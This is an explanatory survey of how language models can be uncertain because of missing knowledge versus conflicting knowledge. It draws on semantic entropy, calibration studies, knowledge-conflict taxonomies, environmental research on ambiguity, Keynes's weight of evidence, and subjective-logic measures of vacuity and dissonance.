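# Conflicting knowledge as a source of uncertainty in language models

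## What it means for a language model to be uncertain

A language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, estimating at each step what is likely to come next. Its answer to a factual question can be uncertain because it has too little relevant information to favour any answer, which is ignorance. The answer can also be uncertain because the model has information that supports two or more incompatible answers, which is conflict.

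Missing knowledge and conflicting knowledge can look identical from outside. A model may not know the birthday of a person who is not famous. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's date of birth and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. For other facts, the sources conflict. While checking a set of short factual questions for errors, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, found that history.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve.

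Suppose a model answers the birthday question with 3 July half the time and 15 June the other half, and splits just as evenly between the two published dates for Nixon. No source supports either birthday, whereas each Nixon date has one. One good document would settle the birthday, but a search on Nixon may return the same disagreement, and someone then has to decide which source to believe.

### From a prompt to a spread of answers

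A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. Given a prompt (the text it has to respond to), it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A decoding procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the text before it. If "3" has probability 0.5 as the start of a date, and "July" has probability 0.8 after "3", then "3 July" has probability 0.4.

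Uncertainty is harder to measure in language models than in older kinds of machine learning. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels and produces one probability distribution over them. A language model produces a new distribution at every token, and the range of possible responses is practically unlimited (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025, *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*).

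The usual workaround is sampling. Decoding can draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often the draws depart from the most likely token. Asking the same question many times and counting the answers gives an estimate of the model's answer distribution. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times and found that, for every model they tested, accuracy rose with the frequency of the most common answer. This is the main reason to treat a wide spread of answers as a warning that the model may be wrong.

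Entropy measures how spread out a model's answers are. For answers with probabilities p, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p, measured in bits. Two equally likely answers each contribute 0.5 × 1, for a total of 1 bit. A 90/10 split gives 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of zero, and one that spread its guesses evenly over all 365 possible birthdays would reach about 8.5 bits. But a model that doesn't know the birthday may not spread its guesses that widely. In the opening example it has settled on two dates, and its entropy is 1 bit, the same as for Nixon.

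Entropy over exact wording overstates uncertainty when a model phrases the same answer in different ways. Suppose ten samples about the capital of France come out as "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "France's capital Paris" three times. Counted as three different answers, they have an entropy of about 1.57 bits, although all ten give the same answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy, which first groups the samples by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each logically implies the other in the context of the question. Semantic entropy adds up the probabilities within each group and takes the entropy over the groups, which is zero here because there is only one group.

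In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the lower semantic entropy about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy over wording. In one of their examples, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. They attribute such splits to a lack of knowledge, but semantic entropy measures only the split, so it would be the same if the cause were two disagreeing sources.

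The method also has smaller weaknesses. The grouping step can draw distinctions that are too fine. In one case it separated answers giving "1998" from answers giving "1 October 1998", and so flagged a correct answer as unreliable. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) reports that estimates from a limited number of samples also tend to be too low, and describes a correction.

A spread of meanings can be harmless when a question has several correct answers. A model asked to name an animal that lives in the desert could correctly name any of a dozen. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) found that as the number of valid answers to a question grew, models' accuracy rose while their measured confidence fell. The valid answers are compatible with each other, so a spread across them is neither ignorance nor conflict.

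### Stated confidence and calibration

An easier approach is to ask the model how confident it is. The user requests a best guess with a percentage, such as "3 July, 50%", and the percentage is the model's stated confidence. This method doesn't require token probabilities, which companies often withhold from outside users. Asking explicitly matters because a model's unprompted wording is a poor guide to its confidence. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge.

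Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are correct. If a model is well calibrated, three quarters of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are right. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on several sets of questions and found that stated confidence averaged 88%, while accuracy was 79%. The gap depended heavily on difficulty. The models were underconfident on easy tests, but on the hardest version of a task about predicting a person's age at death, their confidence averaged 34.2% when the true probability of success was 9.6%.

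Newer models can still be overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, whereas Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came close to calibration when the evidence was easy to find. The gap between confidence and accuracy is much wider on open research problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave 100 unsolved geometry conjectures to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. Its stated chance of success averaged 0.617, but it resolved only about a tenth of them. Still, it tended to give higher chances to the conjectures it went on to resolve.

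Kalai and colleagues trace part of the overconfidence to the way developers train and grade models. Models are often well calibrated after the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, but later stages can make them less so. Most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

Calibration is also a property of a set of answers. A model could assign 50% confidence to every answer it gives about obscure birthdays and disputed dates, be right half the time on both, and be perfectly calibrated. Its user would still not know whether to find a source or compare the sources already at hand.

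### Memory, context and retrieval

A language model draws on two sources of information when it answers a question. Parametric memory is the information stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The context is the text the model is given when it answers, including the question and any accompanying documents.

Whether a fact is in parametric memory depends largely on how often the training text repeats it. Einstein's birthday appears many times, and models rarely get it wrong, but another person's may appear only once, in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit on the error rate for facts like these, which follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

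*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), which compared answers from memory alone with answers from context alone, cautions that one wrong answer from memory does not show that the model lacks the fact. A different prompt or more samples may produce the right answer.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches documents relevant to the question and places them in the context, and the model uses them to compose its answer. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* stresses that RAG, unlike further training, leaves the model's weights unchanged. RAG is a nearly ideal solution for the birthday example, provided that the collection contains the date. In the example of Nixon's retirement, it may place both dates in the context. It can also create a new conflict if a fetched page contradicts what the model had stored.

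### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Researchers have long sorted uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty would go away with more knowledge. For example, a model trained mainly on English has epistemic uncertainty when given text in a language it has rarely seen. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even with more knowledge. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, for which no amount of extra data allows a better forecast than 50% heads.

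A common formula splits total entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts. It uses several models that all fit the training data, and the total is the entropy of their average forecast. The aleatoric part is the average of the models' separate entropies, and the epistemic part is the remainder, which reflects disagreement between the models. If two models both assign 50% to "yes" and 50% to "no", each has an entropy of 1 bit and so does their average forecast, so all of the entropy is aleatoric. If one model assigns 100% to "yes" and the other assigns 100% to "no", each has an entropy of zero, but their average forecast is again 50/50, so the whole bit is epistemic.

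The second case, which resembles the two Nixon dates, is contested. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) show in *Position* that epistemic uncertainty here is maximal for researchers who define it as disagreement, but almost minimal for those who define it by the number of explanations still possible, since only two remain. Measurements don't clearly separate the two kinds of uncertainty either. In one set of experiments they cite, estimates of the two rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

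The distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is harder to apply when a model's output consists of claims about the world. Nixon left the Naval Reserve on one particular day, so the date is not a matter of chance like a coin flip. Yet more training on the same websites would not remove a model's uncertainty about the date, while consulting his service record might. Whether the uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on what the system can consult. Kirchhof and colleagues make a similar point about the release date of the first Harry Potter film, which differs between countries. The uncertainty is irreducible if the model must answer immediately, but not if it can ask which country the user means.

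Beigi, Wang and colleagues (2024) add in *Rethinking the Uncertainty* that people treat these outputs as knowledge and base decisions on them, and that this knowledge may be inconsistent or out of date. A doctor given several contradictory suggested diagnoses does not lack information. The two categories of uncertainty, which were developed for noisy data and imperfect models, have no obvious place for that situation.

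Several researchers have therefore proposed more detailed lists of the sources of uncertainty. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, call the pair too crude and locate uncertainty in the input, the weights, the token probabilities and the decoding. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous input, gaps in knowledge and randomness in decoding. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) distinguishes gaps in knowledge, ambiguous questions and questions with several valid answers. These lists are useful, but none has a separate category for conflicting evidence. Formal theories of belief do, measuring ignorance as vacuity and conflict as dissonance. Kirchhof and colleagues still find the old terms helpful for deciding what data to train on, as long as whoever uses them defines them.

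### Why high confidence is not low uncertainty

Uncertainty, in the sense used here, is about a question and the information that bears on it, while confidence is about a particular answer. Beigi and colleagues give examples of questions that a model may answer confidently although no settled answer exists, such as "What is consciousness and how does it work?" and which stock will perform best in ten years' time. A model might name the same theory of consciousness in all 100 samples, so that its semantic entropy is zero, and assign that answer 95% confidence. Philosophers and scientists would still disagree as widely as before, and the model might be giving the same answer only because its training text favoured that theory.

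Questions that leave something out produce the same effect on a smaller scale. Some test prompts in *Wrong with Confidence* lacked context needed to identify what the question was about. Models tried to answer 471 of these prompts, and they first stated their assumption or mentioned the missing context in only 27 cases.

Models do not always overstate their confidence when they lack the information to answer a question. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models multiple-choice questions that no one could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk on a particular Madrid street corner on a certain day. The models tended to state 25% confidence, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, and the stronger ones were right more often than that. The researchers could check the kiosk's colour, but the question about consciousness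 has no agreed ground truth, meaning an answer against which to score a response, so no one can establish whether 95% was too high.

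## Where the distinction between too little knowledge and conflicting knowledge comes from

The distinction between ignorance and conflict came to language models from research on managing rivers and coasts. Farmers, conservationists and officials who depend on the same water often have to agree on a plan even though they disagree about what the problem is. In the 2000s, researchers in that field began to describe such disagreement as a separate kind of uncertainty. Researchers applied the idea to machine learning in 2022 and to language models in 2024, and its meaning changed in the process.

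### Disagreement as a kind of uncertainty

In *Integrated management of natural resources*, Dewulf, Craps and colleagues (2005) observed that people who share a river may lack scientific knowledge about it, but may also disagree about what is at stake. Framing the issue in very different ways creates ambiguity, which Dewulf and colleagues define as two or more equally plausible interpretations. A frame is the set of background assumptions under which someone interprets evidence, such as a time, a place, a definition or a value. In *Uncertainty of a third kind*, Dewulf (2012) quotes the organisational theorist Karl Weick, "The problem is confusion, not ignorance," and describes frames as selective pictures of reality that mix facts with interests and norms.

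Dewulf's example is a dispute over the Guadiana river in Spain. One side sees the problem as an insufficient supply of water. It argues that agriculture needs the water, that farmers have a right to pump it, and that a transfer of water to another province makes the shortage worse. The other side sees the problem as excessive consumption. It argues that farming disturbs a valuable wetland, that European Union policies favour unsuitable crops, and that some farmers pump illegally because nobody enforces the law.

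Most of these claims can be true together. The two sides differ in which facts they include, which they put at the centre, and what they treat as the wider setting. Better measurements of the river's flow would not end the dispute. Dewulf describes a problem as a gap between the current situation and a desired one, and the two sides desire different things.

*Toward a Relational Concept of Uncertainty* (Brugnach, Dewulf and colleagues, 2008) sets this kind of disagreement beside two more familiar kinds of uncertainty. Its subtitle lists "knowing too little, knowing too differently, and accepting not to know". Knowing too little means having incomplete knowledge, such as imprecise data that better instruments would improve. Accepting not to know is a response to unpredictability that research can't fully remove, such as that of the timing of next year's storms. Knowing too differently means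 that there are multiple knowledge frames, as on the Guadiana.

In a later summary, Dewulf places unpredictability in the world, incomplete knowledge in a person's mind and ambiguity in society. Ambiguity therefore usually involves at least two people, although Dewulf allows that frames can also differ over time.

The word "relational" in the 2008 title refers to the tie between a decision-maker and the thing to be decided. Van den Hoek, Brugnach and colleagues (2014), in *Analysing the cascades of uncertainty in flood defence projects*, explain it with a river whose runoff is uncertain. The runoff may not concern an official until the official has to decide whether to raise the dikes. Following the 2008 paper, they define uncertainty as the lack of an understanding that is both unique and complete. Ignorance means that the understanding is incomplete, and conflict means that there is more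 than one.

These researchers drew the distinction for a practical reason. The usual responses to uncertainty are to do more research, consult experts or put fewer people in charge, but van den Hoek and colleagues consider these unsuitable for resolving ambiguity. *More is not always better* (2011) identifies five other ways of handling it, most of which involve people dealing with each other: rational problem solving, persuasion, learning through dialogue, negotiation and opposition.

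In *Considering uncertainty, awareness and ambiguity as a three-dimensional space*, Boschetti states that more information can reduce uncertainty but not ambiguity, because a person's frame may bias how they process the information. He imagines an environmental scientist with enough evidence to recommend conserving a natural resource, and an economist with enough to recommend exploiting it. Each is confident, but they can't make a recommendation as a team.

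The rule is probably too strong. Van den Hoek and colleagues studied two Dutch coastal projects through interviews, meetings and project documents, and found that important ambiguities were directly related to unpredictability and incomplete knowledge. If two groups disagree about a flood defence partly because nobody knows how the sand will move, finding out may narrow the disagreement. Two projects are not much evidence, but it is reasonable to think that information can settle the part of a dispute that comes from missing knowledge, though not the part that comes from different aims.

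### From rivers to generated text

The idea entered machine learning through a survey of belief theory, a family of formal systems for reasoning from partial or unreliable evidence. In *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making*, Guo, Wan and colleagues (2022) reviewed eight of these systems, including some that measure vacuity and dissonance, and asked how deep learning could use them. They took their three causes of uncertainty (unpredictability, incomplete knowledge and multiple knowledge frames) from the 2008 paper.

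They combined these with an engineer's list of causes, which they credit to Hans-Jürgen Zimmermann. It includes lack of evidence, conflicting evidence, measurement errors and people's limited capacity to process large amounts of information. This list probably explains why their account of multiple knowledge frames covers more than people who see a system differently. It also covers evidence that conflicts because some of it is wrong or irrelevant, which has little to do with frames.

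Beigi and colleagues adapted that account to language models. They separate operational uncertainty, which arises in building and running a model, from output uncertainty, which concerns whether the generated text is a sound basis for a decision. They attribute output uncertainty to two causes. One is a lack of supporting evidence and incomplete knowledge, and the other is multiple knowledge frames and contradicting knowledge. They leave out unpredictability, which Guo and colleagues had kept.

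The definitions of multiple knowledge frames in the two papers are close enough to compare clause by clause.

| Element | Guo and colleagues | Beigi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Central idea | Different interpretations of the same information lead to conflicting views | The same |
| Valid beliefs | Several valid beliefs about one phenomenon | Several valid beliefs about some knowledge or information, often because evidence conflicts |
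| Boundaries and focus | People differ over where a system ends and what or whom to attend to | Absent |
| Faulty evidence | Some information is incorrect or irrelevant | The same |
| Interpretive model | The model used to observe a system may be incorrect at a given time | The model interpreting the data may not suit the current context |
| Ground truth | Absent | There may be no definitive ground truth, or the matter may be controversial |
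| Opinions | Observers hold different subjective views | Users hold different subjective views |

The largest addition is that the definition covers questions without a correct answer. Guo and colleagues write mostly about tasks such as classification, where a correct label normally exists. People ask language models about consciousness, politics and what would have happened if history had gone differently, so a definition for generated text needs to cover such questions. Describing a model as unsuited to the context rather than "not correct" is also an improvement, because a correct rule for adult drug doses can still give the wrong answer for a child.

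Removing the clause about boundaries and focus was a loss, because the clause explained how people can disagree without either side having a fact wrong. Without it, the 2024 definition relies more on conflicting evidence, which it gives as a common reason why several valid beliefs coexist. That makes "valid" hard to interpret. If two beliefs conflict because one depends on a false report, only the other is valid. Dewulf and colleagues avoided this difficulty in 2005 by calling the interpretations equally plausible, since a plausible interpretation can turn out to be wrong.

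Guo and colleagues suggest ways to reduce unpredictability and incomplete knowledge but none for multiple frames, and Beigi and colleagues suggest remedies only for missing evidence. The water researchers had proposed negotiation and dialogue, which are harder to apply to text. On the Guadiana, the people who hold each interpretation can explain what they want and give some of it up, but a doctor reading a model's contradictory diagnoses has no such people to consult and has to decide alone.

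Applying the category to text instead of people is still defensible. A model learns from the writing of people who disagree, so it can produce the farmers' account in one sample and the conservationists' in the next, rather like a person who frames an issue differently on different days. But the text may not show whose account it is or what those people value.

Beigi and colleagues' division into operational and output uncertainty also separates problems that belong together. They count inaccurate or outdated training data as operational uncertainty, along with disagreement among the people who label that data or judge a model's answers. They count contradictions in the model's answers as output uncertainty, even when those problems caused them. If a model learned two dates for Nixon's retirement from two websites and repeats both, the conflict counts as both kinds.

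The meaning of "ambiguity" also changed. Dewulf and colleagues use the word for the presence of several frames at once. Guo and colleagues also use it for a state of information in which an object fits no single category, either because distinctions are missing or because evidence conflicts, and they classify it as epistemic uncertainty. Beigi and colleagues apply it to all output uncertainty, including uncertainty from a simple lack of evidence. The older scheme is still used in environmental research, where *Nine lives of uncertainty in decision-making* (Dewulf and Biesbroek, 2018) lists ambiguity as a third type beside epistemic uncertainty and unpredictability. The difference matters because more knowledge could settle Nixon's retirement date but not the dispute over the Guadiana.

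### Whether the parts form one kind

The 2024 definition covers incorrect evidence, irrelevant evidence, an unsuitable interpretive model, a missing ground truth and users who disagree. These may not belong together, because the best response to a false date on a website is to find and remove it, while a question that has no ground truth contains no error to remove.

How these frameworks treat unreliable evidence supports the objection. Guo and colleagues mention it under all three of their causes of uncertainty. Unreliable data can make a system look unpredictable, discarding unreliable evidence can reduce incomplete knowledge, and incorrect information can produce conflict. Beigi and colleagues also recommend discarding unreliable evidence to address missing support. If false evidence can contribute to every kind of uncertainty, it can't be what distinguishes conflict from the other kinds.

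A defender of the category can reply that its members share an effect, since each can make the same information yield rival answers under different readings. A reading is a way of interpreting a question or a body of evidence so that it yields a definite answer. Trusting Wikipedia over history.com is one reading of the evidence about Nixon, and trusting history.com is another. Applying the adult dosing rule to a child's case and applying the children's rule are also two readings of the same facts. Two users who weigh the same benefits and harms differently also have different readings.

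This reply works only when the effect actually occurs. If every website gave the same wrong date for Nixon's retirement, a model that repeated it would be wrong without any conflict. An irrelevant document causes conflict only if the model mistakes it for a relevant one. The question of which stock will perform best in ten years has no ground truth yet, but it is difficult mainly because the future is unpredictable, and Beigi and colleagues' account of output uncertainty no longer has a category for that. The items on the list are therefore better understood as common causes of conflict than as types of it. They all lead to support for incompatible answers, but they need different solutions.

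### Three questions for sorting hard cases

To separate the cases, it helps to ask whether there is a fact that makes one answer right, whether the rival answers share a frame, and whether more evidence would settle the matter. For Nixon's retirement date, the answer to all three is probably yes, so it makes sense to look for a better source.

The answers are also yes for the birthday of an obscure person, so these questions don't distinguish conflict from ignorance. They help identify the kind of conflict, but only after someone has found that the available information supports incompatible answers.

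The assassination of President Kennedy in 1963 is hard to classify because it seems to involve both too little knowledge and conflicting knowledge. Guo and colleagues use it as an example of epistemic uncertainty from lack of knowledge, asking whether Lee Harvey Oswald killed Kennedy and who organised the assassination. These questions have true answers, the rival accounts are about the same event, and the right evidence would settle the matter if anyone could find it. But there is already plenty of evidence for incompatible answers. The Warren Commission concluded in 1964 that Oswald acted alone, whereas a committee of the House of Representatives concluded in 1979 that there had probably been a conspiracy, relying heavily on a sound recording that a panel of scientists later rejected.

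Beigi and colleagues give a very different example, the question "What is the exact weight of a watermelon?" Any particular watermelon has an exact weight, but the question doesn't identify one. A model might find one page about a 5 kg watermelon and another about a 9 kg one. The pages seem to conflict, but both can be right because they describe different watermelons. More evidence about watermelons would not help, but the user could resolve the uncertainty by specifying which one they meant. The answer to the third question therefore depends on whether "evidence" includes what the user meant.

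Another of their examples asks what would have happened if the US had lost the War of Independence. It is unclear whether this question even has a factual answer. Two historians could answer differently because one imagines a defeat in 1776 and the other a defeat in 1781. Agreeing on a date would bring their frames closer together, though they could still disagree about the following century. Documents about British plans for the colonies would make some answers less plausible, but they couldn't establish which answer is right, because nobody can observe a history that didn't happen.

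Whether evidence can settle the dispute over water in the Guadiana basin depends on how specific the question is. How much water farmers pump is a factual question that meters could settle. Whether the basin has too little supply or too much consumption depends partly on how much farming and how much wetland people want, so answering it also requires a decision about values. If a language model treated the whole dispute as a matter of opinion, its answers would leave out available facts. Treating it all as factual would mean taking a side.

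### The narrower meaning of "knowledge conflict"

Most papers about language models use "knowledge conflict" more narrowly, to mean contradictions among the texts a model is given or between those texts and what it has stored in its parameters. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, divide knowledge conflicts into three types by where the contradiction lies. A context-memory conflict is between the context and the model's parametric memory. An inter-context conflict is between pieces of information in the context, such as two retrieved documents. An intra-memory conflict is within parametric memory, and it appears when a model gives inconsistent answers to rewordings of the same question.

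Nixon's retirement date could produce any of the three kinds of conflict. If a search places both websites in the context, the conflict is inter-context. If the model has stored one date and the search returns only the other, the conflict is context-memory. If the model stored both dates during training, it may give different dates when the question is reworded, which is an intra-memory conflict. Inconsistent answers alone don't prove that a model has stored two dates, because it may be guessing, as with the obscure birthday.

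This three-way split describes where a conflict occurs, while Beigi and colleagues' list describes its possible causes. The two can be combined. For example, the documents in an inter-context conflict may disagree because one is false or because they cover different years. The narrower sense is easier to study, since researchers can place a contradictory document in the context and see which answer the model gives. But it leaves out disputes in which no statement contradicts another. One report might describe how the water transfer hurts farmers on the Guadiana, and another how farming harms the wetland. A search for contradictory sentences might find none, but readers of the two reports would still disagree about what to do.

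## How conflict differs from ignorance in formal terms

Philosophers of probability have long distinguished scarce evidence from evenly balanced evidence. The argument for treating ignorance and conflict as separate states has two premises. The first is that two bodies of evidence can make an answer equally probable even if one contains almost nothing and the other contains a great deal on both sides. The second is that new evidence affects the two cases differently, so they call for different next steps. If both premises are true, the probability of an answer does not fully describe a person's or model's uncertainty about it.

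### Weight and balance

The economist John Maynard Keynes made the distinction in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He called the amount of relevant evidence behind a conclusion the weight of the argument for it. New evidence may raise or lower the probability of the conclusion, but it always adds weight. Speaking loosely, Keynes said that weight measures the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence, while probability measures the difference. Peden (2018) keeps Keynes's phrase "weight of argument" to avoid confusion, because lawyers use "weight of evidence" to mean the balance between the two sides.

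Keynes's example uses two urns of black and white balls. We know the first urn holds equal numbers of each colour, but we know nothing about the proportions in the second. The probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2 for both urns, but the weight of evidence is greater for the first.

More evidence doesn't always narrow the range of likely answers. Keynes imagines a quantity that could be 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, until new evidence shows that it must be 5, 8 or 9. The weight of evidence has increased, yet the remaining values can lie further from the best guess than before. The same can happen when a search replaces a vague idea of a date with two firm candidates that are years apart.

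Keynes doubted that weight had much practical significance. It seemed plausible to him that people should consider it when deciding what to do, but he struggled to think of a clear example. He also saw no principle for deciding when to stop gathering evidence. He returned to the idea in *The General Theory* (1936), where he warned against relying heavily on matters that are "very uncertain". As *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) points out, Keynes explains in a footnote that he does not mean "very improbable" and refers readers to his earlier chapter on weight.

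In *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005), the philosopher James Joyce connects weight to stability. An answer's probability reflects the balance of the evidence, and how little that probability changes when more evidence arrives typically reflects the weight. Suppose someone draws a white ball from each of Keynes's urns and puts it back. The probability that the next ball is white stays at 1/2 for the urn with known proportions, but rises to 2/3 for the other urn if every proportion was equally likely at the start.

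On Joyce's account, someone who has a probability for every possible course of future evidence, as well as for the answer, already has the information about the weight of the evidence. Probability theory can therefore represent the difference between conflict and ignorance, and the argument shows only that a single number per answer is not enough to do so.

### From evidence counts to vacuity and dissonance

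Subjective logic, a belief theory developed by the computer scientist Audun Jøsang, expresses the weight and balance of evidence as numbers. It starts with K possible answers, exactly one of which is right, and a count e of the evidence for each. Guo and colleagues describe the four-step version that most work on neural networks uses.

1. Add 1 to each count to get a parameter, α = e + 1. The parameters define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over the possible sets of probabilities for the answers. Without any evidence, every parameter is 1 and every set of probabilities is equally plausible.
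2. Add up the parameters to get the total S, which equals all the evidence plus K. The expected probability of an answer is α/S.
3. Divide each count by S to get the belief in that answer, b = e/S. The vacuity is u = K/S. The beliefs and the vacuity always sum to 1, so vacuity is the share of belief that the evidence leaves uncommitted.
4. Compare the beliefs with each other to get the dissonance.

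The comparison uses a balance term. For two answers j and k it is Bal(b_j, b_k) = 1 − |b_j − b_k| / (b_j + b_k). The balance is 1 if the beliefs are equal and falls towards 0 as one outgrows the other. If either belief is zero, the balance is 0 by definition. The dissonance is then

diss = Σ_k b_k × [ Σ_{j≠k} b_j Bal(b_j, b_k) / Σ_{j≠k} b_j ].

The part in square brackets is the average balance between answer k and its rivals, weighted toward stronger rivals. *Hyper Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Composite Classification Uncertainty* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three answers have evidence counts of 3, 12 and 12. S is 30, so the beliefs are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, and the vacuity is 0.1. The balance is 1 between the two stronger answers and 0.4 between each of them and the weaker one, so the dissonance is 0.744.

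With only two answers, the dissonance formula simplifies to twice the smaller belief. Vacuity, dissonance and the difference between the two beliefs then add up to 1. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no question can therefore come from missing evidence, balanced evidence or both.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (Hu and Khan, 2021) illustrates the measures with a program that sorts restaurant reviews into positive and negative. One test sentence calls a restaurant the worst the writer has ever eaten at. Another calls a restaurant bad but its food acceptable for the price. A third, "Deep learning is data hungry", isn't a review. The table shows the results for a well-calibrated program, with the positive answer first.

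| Sentence | Parameters | Evidence | Probabilities | Entropy (bits) | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic sentence | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed review | (50, 50) | (49, 49) | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Damning review | (1, 99) | (0, 98) | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 |

For the mixed review, S is 100, so each belief is 0.49, the vacuity is 2/100 = 0.02 and the dissonance is 2 × 0.49 = 0.98. The off-topic sentence has the same probabilities and entropy, but its vacuity is 1 because the program has no relevant evidence. The damning review has as much evidence as the mixed one, but all of it is on one side, so its dissonance is 0. Entropy can also be equal while vacuity differs when there are more than two answers. *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks* (Hu, Ou and colleagues, 2020) compares parameters of (1, 1,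 1) and (50, 50, 50), which have equal entropy but vacuities of 1 and 0.02.

Nixon's retirement date falls between the off-topic sentence and the mixed review. If each website counts as one piece of evidence and the list contains only their two dates, the parameters are (2, 2), and the vacuity and the dissonance are both 0.5. This seems right, since the websites disagree and there are only two of them.

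Splitting the entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts helps somewhat. The parts can be calculated from the range of probabilities that the Dirichlet distribution allows, instead of from several models' forecasts. The epistemic part is then about 0.28 bits for the off-topic sentence, about forty times the 0.007 bits for the mixed review. Zhao (2022), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, therefore goes too far in arguing that the split can't distinguish the two cases, though the aleatoric part is large and the epistemic part small in both. But the split has no category for conflict, so it counts nearly all the uncertainty about the mixed review as aleatoric, as it would for a fair coin.

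### How the two states respond to new evidence

One new piece of evidence for the positive answer changes the off-topic sentence's parameters from (1, 1) to (2, 1) and raises the probability of that answer from 0.5 to 0.67. The same evidence changes the mixed review's parameters from (50, 50) to (51, 50) and raises the probability only to 0.505. Raising it to 0.67 would take 50 new pieces of evidence, all for the positive answer.

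A bet provides the kind of practical example that Keynes found hard to think of. A person who has to bet on one of two equally probable answers wins half the time, whether the uncertainty comes from ignorance or conflict. If the person can buy one more piece of evidence before betting, the expected success rate rises to 67% under ignorance but only 50.5% under conflict. The evidence may well be worth buying under ignorance, but it almost never is under conflict. Someone facing a conflict would do better to find out why the existing sources disagree, or to look for a source far more reliable than any of them.

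Zhao's experiments suggest that the two measures also detect different mistakes. A program had to categorize research papers, authors or products in six datasets that link these items in a network. Of the measures tested, dissonance was the best at flagging items that the program put in the wrong category, and vacuity was the best at flagging items from categories that Zhao left out of the training. The vacuity result is partly due to the method, which trains the program to report high vacuity for items far from any labelled example.

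### Combining sources that disagree

Subjective logic grew out of Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. In this theory, each source divides a total of 1 among the possible answers or sets of them. The share it gives to the set of all possible answers shows how undecided it is.

Dempster's rule combines two independent sources by multiplying their shares. Each product goes to the answers that both shares allow. If the shares have no answer in common, the product counts as conflict. The rule discards the conflict and scales up the remaining products until they sum to 1.

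Suppose one retrieved passage supports date A with weight 0.9, another supports date B with weight 0.9, and each leaves 0.1 undecided. Multiplying each weight from the first passage by each weight from the second gives four products.

| | Second passage: date B (0.9) | Second passage: undecided (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| **First passage: date A (0.9)** | Conflict: 0.81 | Date A: 0.09 |
| **First passage: undecided (0.1)** | Date B: 0.09 | Undecided: 0.01 |

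Dempster's rule discards the 0.81 that represents conflict and divides the other values by their total, 0.19, which gives 0.47 for each date and 0.05 for "undecided". The computer scientist Ronald Yager proposed adding the 0.81 to "undecided" instead, which gives 0.09 for each date and 0.82 for "undecided".

Yager's rule is more cautious, but it makes conflict look like ignorance again. Someone who saw only its result might conclude that both passages were vague, when each was nearly certain. The confusion may do no harm if the next step is to decide whether to answer, since either state can be a reason to hold back. It does more harm if the next step is to choose between searching for more sources and examining the ones already found. *EvidentialRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) applies this kind of rule to retrieved text and lets the user choose how much of the conflict becomes ignorance.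 Moving half of it would give 0.29 to each answer and 0.42 to ignorance.

Dempster's rule preserves some information about the conflict between these two passages, despite the common criticism, which Hossain and colleagues repeat, that it normalises conflict away. When there are two possible answers, a belief of 0.9 with a vacuity of 0.1 corresponds to 18 pieces of evidence. Adding the passages' counts gives (18, 18), which produces exactly the same beliefs and vacuity as Dempster's rule. The conflict is still visible as an even split, with a dissonance of 0.95. The result doesn't show where the conflict came from, because a single passage with 18 pieces of evidence for each date would give the same result.

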